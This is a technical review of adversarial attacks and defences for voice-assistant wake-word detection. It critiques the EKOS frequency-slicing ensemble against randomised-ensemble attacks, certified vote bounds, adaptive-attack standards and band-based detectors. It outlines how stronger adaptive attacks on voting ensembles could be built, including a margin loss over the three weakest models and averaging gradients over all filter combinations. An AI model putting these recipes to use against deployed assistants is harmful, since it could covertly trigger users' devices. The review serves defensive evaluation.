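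Redrawing the slices has a drawback when an attacker can try repeatedly. Suppose a perturbation hidden in a song has a 10% chance of succeeding against each new draw. If the song plays 20 times, with a new draw each time, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If each home instead kept one fixed draw, the song would succeed in about 10% of homes and fail every time in the rest.

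### Attacks on randomised ensembles

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out when choosing between two classifiers at random is better than always using the stronger one. Let η₁ and η₂ be the shares of inputs on which an attacker with a given budget can fool each classifier. Let p be the share on which the attacker can fool either classifier, but not both with the same perturbation. Random choice helps exactly when

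p > |η₁ − η₂|.

The best policy is then to choose between the two classifiers with a fair coin toss, which lowers the attacker's success rate to ½(η₁ + η₂ − p). For example, if the attacker can fool each classifier on 80% of inputs and p is 30%, the success rate falls to 65%. With two such classifiers, it cannot fall below 40%.

Slicing is meant to make p large, but p also depends on the attacker's budget. Suppose two models have orthogonal gradients and each can be fooled by a perturbation of size r. Under a linear approximation, fooling both at once takes a perturbation of size 1.41r. Choosing between them at random therefore helps only when the budget is between r and 1.41r, a range of 3 decibels, because the attacker can fool neither model with a smaller budget and both with a larger one. The theorem covers a single draw, whereas EKOS usually draws several models and takes a vote. Voting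 doesn't help either if one perturbation fools every model.

The same researchers, Dbouk and Shanbhag, had already shown in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) that the usual way of testing such defences makes them look too strong. The standard attack follows the gradient of the models' average loss, which can fail even against two linear classifiers. One perturbation might fool the first classifier and another the second, but the averaged gradient can point between them and produce a perturbation that fools neither.

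Their alternative attack, called ARC, goes through the models one at a time. It pushes the input towards each model's nearest decision boundary and keeps the change only if the ensemble's expected accuracy doesn't rise. They tested it on small colour photographs, using pairs of networks from an earlier defence. One pair was 61.1% accurate under the averaged attack but 40.7% accurate under ARC. A single network trained on adversarial examples scored 45.7% under PGD, so adding a second network and choosing between them at random had made the defence worse.

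Another of their tests, which is closer to EKOS, used three networks trained to have different weaknesses. Each network kept about 87% accuracy against perturbations made for the others, so transfer was low. When one of the three was chosen at random, accuracy was 43.4% under the averaged attack and 14.9% under ARC. Accuracy would have stayed near 67% if each perturbation had fooled just one network. Low transfer between these models gave little protection against a joint attack, which is a good reason to doubt how much the EKOS transfer maps prove.

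The attack that Ahmed and colleagues used against their own ensemble may have a similar flaw. It adds up the models' raw scores for each word and computes one loss from the totals. Suppose one model scores "yes" 10 points above "go", and two others score "go" 2 points above "yes". The total favours "yes" by 6, so the loss is already close to zero and the gradient is tiny, yet "go" wins the vote by two to one. An attack that computed a separate loss for each model, and stopped pushing the models it had already fooled, would suit a vote better. Without such a test, the measured robustness of EKOS could be too high.

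These results come from small image networks, and the 2022 tests drew one network per image. They don't show that random choice is useless. The 2023 paper also presents a training method whose randomised ensembles are about as robust as strong single networks or full ensembles. They need less computation than full ensembles because only one network runs on each input. EKOS loses part of this saving because it runs several models at a time so that they can vote.

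### Whether weak defences add up

He, Wei and colleagues (2017) raised a broader objection in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, where they used small perturbations to defeat three image-classifier defences that each combined several weaker ones.

One of the three, feature squeezing, compares a classifier's outputs on the original image, a smoothed copy and a copy with fewer colours. On handwritten digits, fooling the combination took a perturbation 23% larger than fooling its strongest component. Another defence added specialist classifiers for commonly confused digits to a general one. Getting all the relevant classifiers to agree on a wrong digit took perturbations 81% larger than fooling an ordinary classifier. For the last defence, He and colleagues combined three unrelated detectors of adversarial examples, which raised the average perturbation needed from 0.11 to 0.18 in L2 norm, an increase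 of about 60%.

They suggest that transfer made the attacker's task easier, but perturbations made for one detector fooled another anywhere from 18% to 96% of the time, depending on the pair. As with the EKOS slices, low transfer wouldn't rule out a joint attack.

Increases of 60% and 81% are about 4 and 5 decibels, close to the 4.8 decibels calculated earlier for three models with orthogonal gradients. He and colleagues called the defences ineffective because the altered images still looked much like the originals. In audio, an extra 4 or 5 decibels could make a perturbation audible if it was already near the threshold of hearing, but would make little difference if it was well below. EKOS claims only to make attacks harder, so the dispute is partly about how much harder they must become for the defence to be worthwhile.

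Ahmed and colleagues cite this work and reply that ensembles are especially easy to defeat when all the models receive the same features, whereas the models in their ensemble receive different frequencies. The reply is somewhat persuasive, since slicing can remove far more of a perturbation than smoothing an image does. But it is only partly true for the half of the EKOS filter pairs that share a whole band.

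*ATHENA* (2020) takes the opposite view to He's team. Much like EKOS, it transforms the data in many ways, trains a classifier on each version, and combines the outputs, for example by majority vote. The paper reports that any set of only two or three transformations is unlikely to work against every type of attack, but that many different ones can make up for each other's weaknesses. EKOS has nine filters, all of one kind, so it offers less variety than this argument calls for.

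### A lead large enough to be safe

A vote can provide a guarantee, though only against perturbations confined to certain frequencies. Suppose the assistant runs models behind all nine filters instead of drawing a few, and a perturbation reaches m of them. The other 9 − m models receive unchanged audio and return the same labels as before. In the worst case, all m affected models had voted for the winner and now switch to the runner-up. Each switch reduces the lead by two, so if n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up on clean audio, the winner is safe when

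n₁ − n₂ > 2m.

A perturbation inside one band reaches three filters and can change three votes, so the result is safe only if the lead exceeds six. An attack can reduce an 8–1 vote only to 5–4, but it can turn a 7–2 vote into 4–5. If the perturbation lies in an edge overlap and reaches six filters, the lead must exceed 12, which is impossible with nine votes.

With ideal filters, the guarantee holds no matter how loud the perturbation is or how the attacker computes it. It also applies to audio that may already have been perturbed. If the winner leads by more than six votes on the received audio, no perturbation inside a single band can have changed the winner.

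The assistant could also cover the edge overlaps by waking only when at least seven of the nine models return the wake word. A perturbation that reaches six filters can add at most six false votes, so it couldn't wake the assistant during speech that none of the models would otherwise mistake for the wake word. However, the assistant would miss more wake words, about one in 12 if each model is right 88% of the time and errors are independent. That is probably too many for a commercial product, but more accurate models would miss fewer.

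The argument follows *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020), which used it to protect image classifiers against stickers. The network classifies an image one vertical strip at a time and counts the resulting labels. A photograph 32 pixels wide has 32 strips, each four pixels wide, with the last few wrapping around the edge. A sticker five pixels wide touches 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 of them, so a lead of 16 votes guarantees that the winner stays the same, provided that ties go to the original winner. On small colour photographs, the method classified 83.8% of clean images correctly and guaranteed the right answer against any such sticker for 57.6%. An earlier method achieved 47.8% and 30.3%.

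They trained one network for all strips and encoded missing pixels with a value that no real pixel can have. Both choices could improve a vote over audio slices. An audio defence could mark missing mel channels the same way, and one model might then serve all nine filters. That model might also cope better with shifted cut-offs, because its input would show which channels are missing.

Their network can also abstain or return several labels, depending on how strong the evidence is. This raised the guaranteed accuracy on handwritten digits from 22.2% to 53.2%, but by less than one point on photographs. Strips of a digit are often blank, which is rare for strips of a photograph. Abstention might help with speech too, since some slices contain very little sound. In EKOS, a model that receives almost no sound still has to return a label, perhaps "silence" or "unknown", and that label counts against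 the correct word.

Levine and Feizi also tried giving the network two separate strips at once, much as EKOS joins two bands. The best guaranteed accuracy on digits fell from 53.2% to 39.2%. A second strip gives the network more information but also makes the sticker more likely to touch its input. Similarly, a perturbation inside one band would reach one of six single-band models, but it reaches three of the nine EKOS models. Single-band models would allow a stronger guarantee if they were accurate enough, but the listening experiments described earlier make that doubtful for the highest and lowest bands.

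Guarantees of this type can fail abruptly when a perturbation grows slightly. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) criticises a related defence, PatchGuard, for offering no protection against a patch even slightly larger than the designer expected. In the nine-filter vote, widening a perturbation by a few hertz into a region where filters overlap can double the number of filters it reaches. Leaky filters would also let a perturbation reach more filters, even if the attacker did not widen it.

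The guarantee does not cover a faint perturbation spread over the whole input. When Levine and Feizi tested one on photographs, their strip classifier was somewhat less accurate than an undefended network. An ordinary PGD attack on audio also spreads over the spectrum, so the guarantee covers only an attacker who chooses or has some reason to stay within one band. The guarantee would be more useful as a check on the filters than as the main protection.

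### Votes and scores

Voting on labels ignores how confident each model is. A near-certain "go" counts as one vote, and so does a "no" that barely outscores the alternatives. Combining the models' scores would use this difference, and research on spoofing detection suggests how much this can help.

A spoofing detector decides whether a voice is genuine or artificial. In *Spoofing Attack Detection using the Non-linear Fusion of Sub-band Classifiers*, Tak, Patino and colleagues trained six detectors on different frequency ranges and a seventh on the full band. They then trained several methods to combine the seven scores. The table gives equal error rates on the ASVspoof 2019 test data. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where a detector rejects genuine speech as often as it accepts artificial speech.

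| Detector | Equal error rate |
|---|---|
| Single frequency range, best and worst | 10.59% and 15.50% |
| Full band alone | 3.50% |
| All seven, logistic regression | 4.50% |
| All seven, linear fusion | 3.38% |
| All seven, non-linear fusion | 2.92% |

Traces of artificial speech may appear in only one frequency range, where perhaps one detector out of seven picks them up. A simple majority would outvote that detector, and a weighted sum may dilute its score. A non-linear rule can be trained to flag audio on the basis of one very low score, but it improved on the full-band detector by only about half a percentage point, and logistic regression made the result worse.

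Tak and colleagues tested synthetic and converted speech, not adversarial perturbations. Adding scores is seriously weak against an attacker who knows the models, because one model's extreme score can outweigh all the others. A vote limits each model to the same influence, and the guarantee depends on that limit. Hard votes are therefore the safer choice for EKOS, although capping each model's score would keep some of the information that hard votes discard.

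A learned rule could also take into account which models disagree. If every model that receives band 1 returns "yes" and the rest return "go", a perturbation in band 1 is a likely explanation. Counting votes ignores that pattern. But an attacker who knows the rule can design the perturbation to avoid suspicious patterns, as He's team did with the combined detectors.

### The delay from collecting votes

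Ahmed and colleagues measured the delay with ten models on five devices: three on each of two computers, two on another laptop and one on each of two phones. Over 100 requests, the mean was 0.32 seconds and the median 0.21. Delays ranged from 0.20 to 1.53 seconds, so a few slow replies account for most of the gap between the mean and the median.

The models use very little of this time. On one core of a Google Pixel 1 phone, each takes between 1.1 and 10.1 milliseconds, so running three in a row takes at most about 30 milliseconds. Most of the delay must come from sending requests and waiting for replies. Because the devices work in parallel, adding another need not lengthen the wait unless it is slower than the rest.

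The researchers consider the delay acceptable because the cloud takes a similar time to check a wake word. They didn't test this with users, who might well notice a pause of 1.5 seconds. A deadline for replies would prevent such pauses, but it would sometimes leave fewer votes to count.

A single assistant can avoid the network by running all the models itself. At the phone's speeds, running all nine filters one after another would take at most about 91 milliseconds, so the full vote needed for the guarantee could be faster than collecting votes from other devices. However, all the models would then receive audio recorded from nearly the same place in the room.

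## Results against attackers who know the defence

In simulations, Ahmed and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the voting models. They also played adversarial recordings in a laboratory, where many failed for reasons that may have had little to do with the defence. Their tests on Amazon Echo devices used voting without slicing.

### Attacks in simulation

Ahmed and colleagues tested ensembles of one, three and five models, drawing five random ensembles of each size. They compared these with a full-band TC-ResNet8, the most robust of their undefended models. They don't report how many of the 3,081 clips in their 12-label test set they attacked in simulation.

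Every attack ran PGD for 100 steps on a single loss computed from the models' summed scores. Plain PGD limited only the change to each sample. A masked version also penalised any part of the perturbation above the masking threshold, and a room version averaged the loss over 20 simulated rooms. The perturbation budget ranged from 0 to 0.05.

The researchers plotted the false activation rate, the share of adversarial examples that produce the attacker's keyword, against the budget, but they describe the curves only in general terms. The attacker needed a larger budget to reach the same rate when the ensemble had more models. The room version caused fewer false activations than the other two at low budgets. Randomly shifting the cut-offs by up to 200 Hz produced similar curves.

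The reported results omit how much larger the budget had to be, which is the most important number in this test. The linear calculation used earlier gives a rough estimate. If the gradients are orthogonal and the cap grows in step with the L2 norm, fooling two of three models takes a cap 1.41 times as large as fooling one, and fooling three of five takes a cap 1.73 times as large. Smaller increases would suggest that the models share weaknesses.

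Raising the perturbation budget an attack needs matters most when that budget is low. Suppose the speech in a clip has a root-mean-square level of 0.1. A perturbation that uses the whole of a 0.05 cap is then only 6 decibels quieter than the speech, so listeners would easily notice it. Raising the required budget from 0.02 to 0.04 would add little, because the attack was already loud, but raising it from 0.002 to 0.004 could make an inaudible attack audible.

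Ahmed and colleagues also plotted false activations against the perturbation power that reached the models, to show that larger ensembles make attacks easier to hear. The axis labels in Ahmed's thesis make this figure hard to interpret. Read as labelled, the whole axis for plain and masked PGD covers only about a quarter of a decibel, too small a difference for a listener to notice. But raising the perturbation cap from 0.01 to 0.05 should add 14 decibels if the attack uses all of it. Perhaps the attack used very little of the perturbation it was allowed, or the power measure includes a constant that hides most of the variation.

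### Why slicing weakened the masked attack

Frequency masking hides a perturbation at frequencies near those of loud speech, and the loudest part of a vowel is often below 1,000 Hz. An attacker can fool a full-band model with energy hidden there. A model behind filter (3,6) receives only 1,650 to 2,900 Hz and 6,000 to 8,000 Hz, so that energy never reaches it, and those bands often contain too little speech to hide much.

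The two parts of the attacker's loss then conflict, because lowering the classification loss requires energy inside the slice, while the masking penalty pushes that energy towards louder speech outside it. Ahmed and colleagues report that the perturbations no longer satisfied the masking constraint and that the attack in effect became plain PGD, able to fool the models but no longer hidden.

This is the best evidence in the paper that slicing itself makes an attack harder, because the explanation depends on which frequencies each model receives. It would be more convincing if the researchers had reported how far the perturbations rose above the masking threshold and had run a listening test. The outcome also depends on the weight of the masking penalty. A heavier penalty might have produced fewer false activations but quieter perturbations, which an attacker with many potential victims might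 prefer.

Slicing doesn't remove all the sound that can hide a perturbation either. Every EKOS filter includes a low band, where speech is usually strong. An attacker could also choose recordings that are loud in the bands the models receive, such as dense music. The threat model allows for music, but the tests used spoken commands.

### Ninety recordings in a laboratory

For the playback test, Ahmed and colleagues made 90 adversarial examples with plain PGD and 90 with the room version, all aimed at ensembles of five models. They played the examples in the laboratory described earlier and recorded them on several devices. The attacker had used the same models and filters, but the researchers assigned them to devices at random and repeated the evaluation ten times. The table gives the percentage of recordings classified as the word actually spoken.

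| Device | Plain PGD | PGD with simulated rooms |
|---|---|---|
| MacBook Pro laptop | 33.78 | 37.22 |
| iPad tablet | 28.67 | 36.44 |
| Dell PC with directional microphone | 39.00 | 48.89 |
| Dell laptop | 34.33 | 41.11 |
| Pixel XL phone | 33.33 | 34.00 |
| Vote of all five | 46.89 | 54.33 |

The vote was right more often than any single device. It beat the average device by 13.1 percentage points under plain PGD and by 14.8 points under the room version, and it beat the best device by 7.9 and 5.4 points. With 90 recordings, each of the vote's scores has a standard error of about 5 points, and repeating the evaluation with the same recordings doesn't remove that uncertainty. Comparisons between devices are somewhat more precise because all of them received the same recordings.

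These figures give little evidence of how well EKOS resists an attack that survives playback. Ahmed and colleagues report that the same adversarial examples had reduced accuracy to zero in simulation. The models and filters had not changed, so the recovery to 46.89% must come from playback through a real loudspeaker, room and microphone. Plain PGD doesn't account for playback, and an undefended model might have recovered just as much. The researchers didn't play comparable attacks to full-band models, so it is unknown how much accuracy they would have recovered.

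The version of the attack that simulated rooms was meant to survive playback, but it did worse than plain PGD. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the simulated rooms only approximated real ones, that the simulation left out microphone noise and distortion, and that success averaged over many rooms doesn't guarantee success in a particular one. The attack may also have used too few rooms, with 20 compared to 1,000 for Qin's team and more than 700 for Protopopov. An attacker with more computing time could probably do better.

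The vote's accuracy also suggests that many attacks failed to produce the attacker's intended word. If five devices were each right 33.8% of the time and their errors were independent, three or more would be right in only 22% of cases, but the vote was right in 47%. Most likely, the correct word often won with two votes because the other three devices gave different wrong answers. Successful attacks would have produced the same wrong word on most of the devices.

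Ahmed and colleagues treat every wrong answer as a successful attack, which probably overstates the risk of waking an assistant. The share of votes for the attacker's word would be more useful, but they don't report it for this test.

### Filters redrawn after the attack

In another test, the researchers used the same kinds of recordings on ensembles of three, five and seven models with newly drawn filters and architectures. They repeated the draw ten times. Every device was more accurate than when the attacked models were in use, and the vote was again more accurate than single devices. These results also appear only as a chart.

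Some improvement was almost inevitable because the attacker had computed nothing for most of the new models. Five independent draws cover an average of four of the nine filters, so a newly drawn model has about a 45% chance of using a filter the attacker had already covered. With four architectures, the chance that both its filter and its architecture match those of a model the attacker had covered is about 13%.

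The test measures whether a perturbation made for one ensemble transfers to another. This is useful for judging attacks that use a fixed recording on a streaming site, because the attacker can't know which filters each home will draw. But an attacker who knows that EKOS redraws its filters would optimise over many possible draws from the start. Ahmed and colleagues note that guaranteed success requires attacking all possible combinations at once, but they don't report such an attack.

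### Separating slicing from voting and playback

Each comparison in the study changes several things at once.

| Comparison | What differs |
|---|---|
| Full-band model and sliced ensemble, in simulation | Slicing, number of models, architectures |
| One sliced model and five, in simulation | Number of models, variety of slices and architectures |
| One device and five, in the laboratory | Voting, variety of positions and microphones |
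| Attacked and redrawn models, in the laboratory | Filters and architectures, changed after the attack |
| One Echo and five | Voting, variety of positions and devices |

The study includes attacks on five sliced models but none on five full-band models, so the increase in the required budget could come mainly from using several different networks, with slicing adding little. The simulated curves for one sliced model come closest to isolating the effect of slicing, but that model's architecture varied, while the full-band model was always a TC-ResNet8.

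Placing devices in separate rooms can also help, because each device receives the sound with different echoes and the attacker has to find a perturbation that works through all of them. The echoes would make this harder even if every device ran the same full-band model. EKOS can benefit from this, but a single assistant running several slices would benefit little.

### Two recordings against five Echo devices

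In the Echo test, which used no slicing, the researchers played two adversarial recordings for the wake word "Echo" from Devil's Whisper, an earlier attack. According to *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), that attack combines a substitute model, built by querying the target, with a stronger recogniser whose parameters the attacker knows. The attack doesn't account for a group vote.

Most of the protection in the original layout came from distance, since the loudspeaker was 0.7 metres from the nearest device but between 2.6 and 3 metres from the others. Success rates on the five devices were 0.7, 0, 0, 0 and 0.1. The group never woke, because the vote needs three devices and only two ever responded.

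The researchers then placed every device 1 metre from the loudspeaker. The attack's success rates against the individual devices became 60%, 70%, 15%, 0% and 90%, an average of 47%. It woke the group in 45% of attempts, so voting gave almost no protection compared with the average device, though it did help compared with the most vulnerable one.

If the devices had responded independently at these rates, at least three would have woken together 44.6% of the time, almost exactly the observed rate. The vote failed because three devices were easy to fool, and in that case it would fail often even if the devices' errors were independent. In the earlier test of accidental activations, by contrast, each device woke rarely but several often woke for the same phrase.

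All the reported rates are multiples of 0.05, which fits two recordings played ten times each. With 20 attempts, a 45% success rate has a standard error of 11 percentage points. Two recordings also can't represent adversarial audio in general. Ahmed and colleagues conclude only that voting could reduce adversarial activations when the attack isn't adaptive, and the second layout gives weak support even for this claim.

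### What the paper proves

Ahmed and colleagues claim in their abstract that EKOS will "provably" force an attacker to change more of the spectrum. They also say there that it makes adversarial activations harder to produce, a weaker claim that fits the simulated results better. The stronger wording appears again in the thesis.

Ahmed and colleagues argue that each model the attacker has to fool adds a constraint, and that more constraints should require a larger perturbation if the models' gradients are linearly independent. They present this as intuition and give no theorem.

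One useful result does follow without any assumption about gradients. Let r₁ ≤ r₂ ≤ r₃ ≤ r₄ ≤ r₅ be the smallest perturbations that fool each of five models alone. If the assistant wakes only when at least three models return the wake word, a successful perturbation must fool three of them, so

‖δ‖ ≥ r₃.

A five-model vote is therefore at least as hard to fool as its median model. It may be no harder, because one perturbation could fool three models at once. As shown earlier, linear independence does little to rule this out.

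The bound also compares the vote only with its own sliced models, while a user wants to know whether the vote is more robust than an undefended full-band model. Slicing could make each model easier to fool. Suppose fooling the full-band model takes a perturbation of size R, and fooling one sliced model takes a perturbation of size r. If the sliced models' gradients are orthogonal, fooling three of them takes 1.73r, so the vote is more robust only if r is more than 0.58R. If the cosines between the gradients are 0.25, r must be more than 0.71R.

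These results don't show that the attacker must change more of the spectrum. With ideal filters, the perturbation has to reach a majority of the models, but it can do that from within a single 50 Hz overlap between band edges, as calculated earlier. Fooling the models by changing only that strip may be impossible in practice, but the paper doesn't prove this. It also doesn't give a certified bound, which is a perturbation size below which the system's answer for a given recording cannot change.

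### Standards for an adaptive attack

Testing a defence with an adaptive attack, one designed for that defence, isn't enough if the attack is weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen published defences, almost all of which had already been tested with adaptive attacks. Their new attacks were simpler than the original ones and used existing techniques, yet they substantially reduced the accuracy of every defended model, in most cases to that of an undefended model.

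Two of the thirteen defences were ensembles, and another protected speech recognition by checking whether part of a recording gave a transcript consistent with the whole. The successful attacks on both ensembles relied partly on better optimisation, which can mean more steps, repeated attempts or an attack that doesn't use gradients, depending on the defence. Tramèr and colleagues stress that no single attack would have worked against all thirteen and that their results don't make the underlying ideas worthless. Ahmed and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that attackers can target a whole ensemble, but their own test follows few of its recommendations.

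The most important recommendation for EKOS is to use a consistent loss, one whose best value means that the attack has succeeded. The loss from summed scores fails this test, as the earlier example with three models showed. A loss aimed at the vote could start from each model's margin,

mᵢ = (score for the target word) − (highest score for any other word),

which is positive when model i returns the target. For five models, the attacker would minimise the sum of the three smallest values of

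max(0, κ − mᵢ),

where κ is a small positive safety margin. The sum is zero only when at least three models return the target. Five models form only ten groups of three, so the attacker could also attack each group separately and keep the quietest perturbation that works.

Tramèr and colleagues describe the standard method for attacking randomised defences, such as random filters. The method, expectation over transformation, averages the gradient over random draws of the defence, much as the room attack averages over simulated rooms. EKOS has only 36 combinations of filter and architecture, so an attacker could include all of them in the average at every step. By the voting formula used earlier, a perturbation that fools 60% of the combinations would fool a majority of five independently drawn models 68% of the time. Random shifts in the cut-offs and different rooms can't all be listed, so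 the attacker would sample those at each step.

Ahmed and colleagues chose 100 steps to approximate the shortest distance to the decision boundary, but they don't report checking whether more steps, or restarts from different random points, would do better. In *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization*, Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues (2026) checked this on the same collection of command words. They ran four attacks for 50 steps with two restarts and confirmed that more steps or restarts didn't lower accuracy further.

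A recording counted as robust only if the model classified it correctly under all four attacks. The table gives the results for keyword spotting on one of the defended models.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard adaptive version of PGD | 69.5% |
| Attack on the classifier's margin | 68.4% |
| Attack on the internal representation | 76.7% |
| Attack shaped by masking | 79.5% |
| All four combined | 67.4% |

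Testing with only the masking attack would have made the model look 12 points more robust. The margin attack alone came within a point of the combined result, which is a good reason to try a margin attack against EKOS.

Testing the claim about the spectrum requires an attack confined to chosen frequencies. After each step, the attacker would set the perturbation's Fourier coefficients outside those frequencies to zero, transform the result back into a waveform and scale it down to meet the cap. Clipping the waveform instead would put energy back outside the chosen frequencies. Running the attack on a single edge overlap, then on one band, two bands and the full spectrum, would show how much bandwidth the attacker needs and how much extra power a narrow perturbation requires.

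Width and overlap need separate tests. The width sweep proposed earlier uses single models, so overlap can't affect the result. Overlap can be tested with the nine existing filters by comparing a group that shares a band, such as (1,4), (1,5) and (1,6), with a group that shares only edges, such as (1,4), (2,5) and (3,6). The experimenter would find the smallest L2 perturbation for each model alone and for all three together, using one architecture throughout. A useful measure is

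‖δ_joint‖ / √(r₁² + r₂² + r₃²),

where the r values are the sizes for the single models. If the filters share nothing, the result is 1. A lower value means that one perturbation is doing work on several models, and the difference between the groups shows how much the shared band contributes.

Experimenters should also run every attack against full-band ensembles with the same number of models and the same architectures, training recordings and rooms. Before a playback test, they should confirm that the attack still wakes an undefended model when played through the loudspeaker. Otherwise, a high score for the defended system may only mean that the attack didn't survive playback.

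### Later work on robust keyword spotting

As of October 2026, no other group appears to have published a replication of EKOS or an attack on it. Ahmed's 2024 thesis repeats the original experiments without adding stronger attacks. Later robust keyword spotters use other approaches.

*SpotOn* (Jabbeen, Kumar and Sen, 2024) describes a system that combines a transformer network with processing that breaks the waveform down, discards some of the information and rebuilds an estimate of the audio. The researchers first compared eight kinds of network under three attacks. The transformer was the most accurate under attack, and perturbations transferred to it least, but it wasn't robust enough against white-box attacks, so they added the audio processing. They report 98% accuracy on clean commands and what they call decent robustness under attack.

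SpotOn also checks for a series of very similar recordings, which may mean that someone is using the device to develop an attack. This can't stop a white-box attacker, who can work on a copy of the model without querying the device. SpotOn doesn't give different frequency bands to different classifiers, so its results don't show how well the EKOS design works.

Jabbeen and colleagues also rearranged the audio features in a different secret order for each device and trained the device's model on that order. This worked well when the attacker didn't know the model but failed against a white-box attacker. The random filters in EKOS offer a different kind of protection, because the device can keep changing them, but this result is a reason to test EKOS against an attacker who knows the current filters.

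Mousavi and colleagues have published much fuller results under attack. They trained three large pretrained speech networks so that a perturbation would move their internal representations as little as possible at every layer. For each task, they then trained a simple classifier to leave a wide margin between words. If the perturbation moves the representation by less than that margin, the classifier's answer can't change.

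The attacks were untargeted and kept the perturbation 30 decibels below the speech, at about 3% of its amplitude. The table shows keyword-spotting accuracy before and after the defence.

| Network | Clean, before | Attacked, before | Clean, after | Attacked, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2 Large | 95.2% | 5.5% | 92.3% | 67.4% |
| HuBERT Large | 94.2% | 5.9% | 91.2% | 69.4% |
| WavLM Large | 96.1% | 7.5% | 93.1% | 71.6% |

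Training the whole Wav2Vec2 network on adversarial examples for this one task did better still, with 82.9% accuracy under attack and 91.0% on clean audio. This result weakens one argument for EKOS. Ahmed and colleagues reject adversarial training partly because it usually lowers clean accuracy too much for a voice assistant. Here it lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points, which might still be too much for a product, but raised accuracy under attack by 77.4 points.

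These results don't show that adversarial training would beat slicing on a small device. Mousavi and colleagues used networks far larger than those in EKOS and fed the attacks to the models without playing them through loudspeakers. Their attacker only had to cause any error, which is easier than producing a chosen wake word. Their perturbations were also much quieter than the loudest ones in the EKOS tests. If speech is at the same assumed level of 0.1, a perturbation that fills the 0.05 cap is 24 decibels louder than Mousavi's limit.

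Ahmed and colleagues suggest combining EKOS with adversarial training but don't test the combination. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone, because the attacks used in training were too weak. Training sliced models against the summed-score attack could have the same problem, so the stronger attack on the vote would be needed first.

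## Other defences built on frequency bands, and tasks beyond single words

Several other defences work on frequency bands but use a single classifier. They run it on the recording as received and again after disturbing or removing some frequencies, and treat the recording as an attack if the answer changes. These detectors are easy to add because the classifier needs no retraining. However, they usually just reject a suspicious recording, while a vote over slices may still find the right word.

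### Adding noise to one band at a time

Rajaratnam and Kalita (2018), in *Noise Flooding for Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples Against Automatic Speech Recognition*, tested a detector of this kind on spoken command words. It adds random noise to a recording and raises the noise level step by step until the classifier changes its answer. That level is the recording's flooding score. Classifiers tolerate random noise fairly well on ordinary speech but less well on adversarial examples, so the detector flags recordings with low scores.

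The researchers computed five scores for each recording, one with noise across the whole spectrum and four with noise in a single band 2,000 Hz wide. In the table, precision is the share of flagged recordings that were adversarial, and recall is the share of adversarial recordings that the detector flagged.

| Noise added | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Whole spectrum | 89.8% | 93.1% |
| 0–2,000 Hz | 88.3% | 94.5% |
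| 2,000–4,000 Hz | 88.3% | 92.5% |
| 4,000–6,000 Hz | 86.3% | 92.5% |
| 6,000–8,000 Hz | 82.0% | 91.5% |
| All five, majority vote | 88.0% | 93.6% |
| All five, trained decision trees | 91.8% | 93.5% |

Dividing the noise into bands helped only a little, since noise across the whole spectrum alone did nearly as well as the best combination. Noise in any one band exposed more than 90% of the attacks. The detector therefore seems to depend mainly on how close a recording is to the boundary between two labels, and much less on which frequencies the attacker disturbed.

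The precision figures depend on a test set in which almost half of the recordings were adversarial. They imply that the best detector also flagged about 8% of ordinary recordings. If only one recording in 1,000 were adversarial, about 1% of its alarms would be genuine.

All the adversarial examples came from one attack, a genetic algorithm that took no account of the detector. An attacker who knew about the detector could keep optimising after the label changed, until the false label withstood as much noise as a genuine one. This would take a larger perturbation, but Rajaratnam and Kalita didn't measure how much larger. They cite the attacks by He et al. on combined image defences as a reason for caution.

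### Attacks that stay at low frequencies

In *Isolated and Ensemble Audio Preprocessing Methods for Detecting Adversarial Examples*, Rajaratnam, Shah and Kalita (2018) processed each recording in six ways and checked whether the label changed. They used a band-pass filter, four kinds of audio compression, and a method that slightly stretched and panned the sound. The band-pass filter alone had 97.3% precision but only 40.6% recall, because most adversarial examples kept their false label after filtering. Flagging a recording when at least two of the six methods changed its label gave 93.5% precision and 91.2% recall.

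To study the attacks that this combination missed, Rajaratnam and colleagues measured how far the perturbation in each adversarial example had moved the recording's average frequency. The mean shift was 1,176 Hz for detected examples and 988 Hz for undetected ones, a statistically significant difference. The researchers infer that the undetected perturbations were concentrated at lower frequencies, where they are hard to remove without damaging the speech.

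The inference is plausible but not certain, because a quieter perturbation would also shift the average less, whatever its frequencies. The two groups also overlap heavily, with standard deviations of 590 and 464 Hz.

An attacker who knows about a band-pass filter has good reason to use the frequencies that speech needs, because the filter must let them through. Slicing only partly solves this problem, because a perturbation spread over the three low bands still enters every slice.

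Staying at low frequencies would probably also help an attacker against Nielsen and Tan's detector, which did best with features that have fine resolution at high frequencies. The detector was more accurate on pauses than on speech, presumably because a faint perturbation stands out when nobody is talking, so an attacker could leave the pauses unaltered. With background noise, the best features averaged 0.813 across six kinds of noise at five levels, compared with 0.981 in quiet recordings, on the scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Nielsen and Tan didn't test an attacker who knew about the detector.

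### A filter that changes with every sample

A fixed filter is easy to include in an attack, so Tao, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *FIRM*, made theirs random. FIRM transcribes each recording with and without the filter and flags it if the two transcripts differ too much. The filter is recursive, which means that each output sample depends on earlier outputs as well as on the input. With the default settings, output sample i is

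y_i = c₀x_i + c₁x_{i−1} + c₂x_{i−2} + c₃y_{i−1} + c₄y_{i−2}.

For every output sample, the filter draws five new coefficients between 0 and 1 and scales them to add up to 1.

A weighted average of neighbouring samples weakens high frequencies. If all five coefficients stayed at their average of 0.2, the filter would, by calculation, pass 80% of the amplitude at 1,000 Hz, 52% at 2,000 Hz and 16% at 4,000 Hz for audio sampled at 16,000 Hz. Redrawing the coefficients also adds noise that rises and falls with the signal and spreads to frequencies the input didn't contain. FIRM is therefore more like noise flooding than the random choice of slices in EKOS, where each filter stays fixed while it processes a recording.

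Tao and colleagues tested adaptive attacks on 100 recordings. The detection score of a fixed recursive filter fell from 0.99–1.00 to 0.62–0.76, but the randomised filter still scored at least 0.96.

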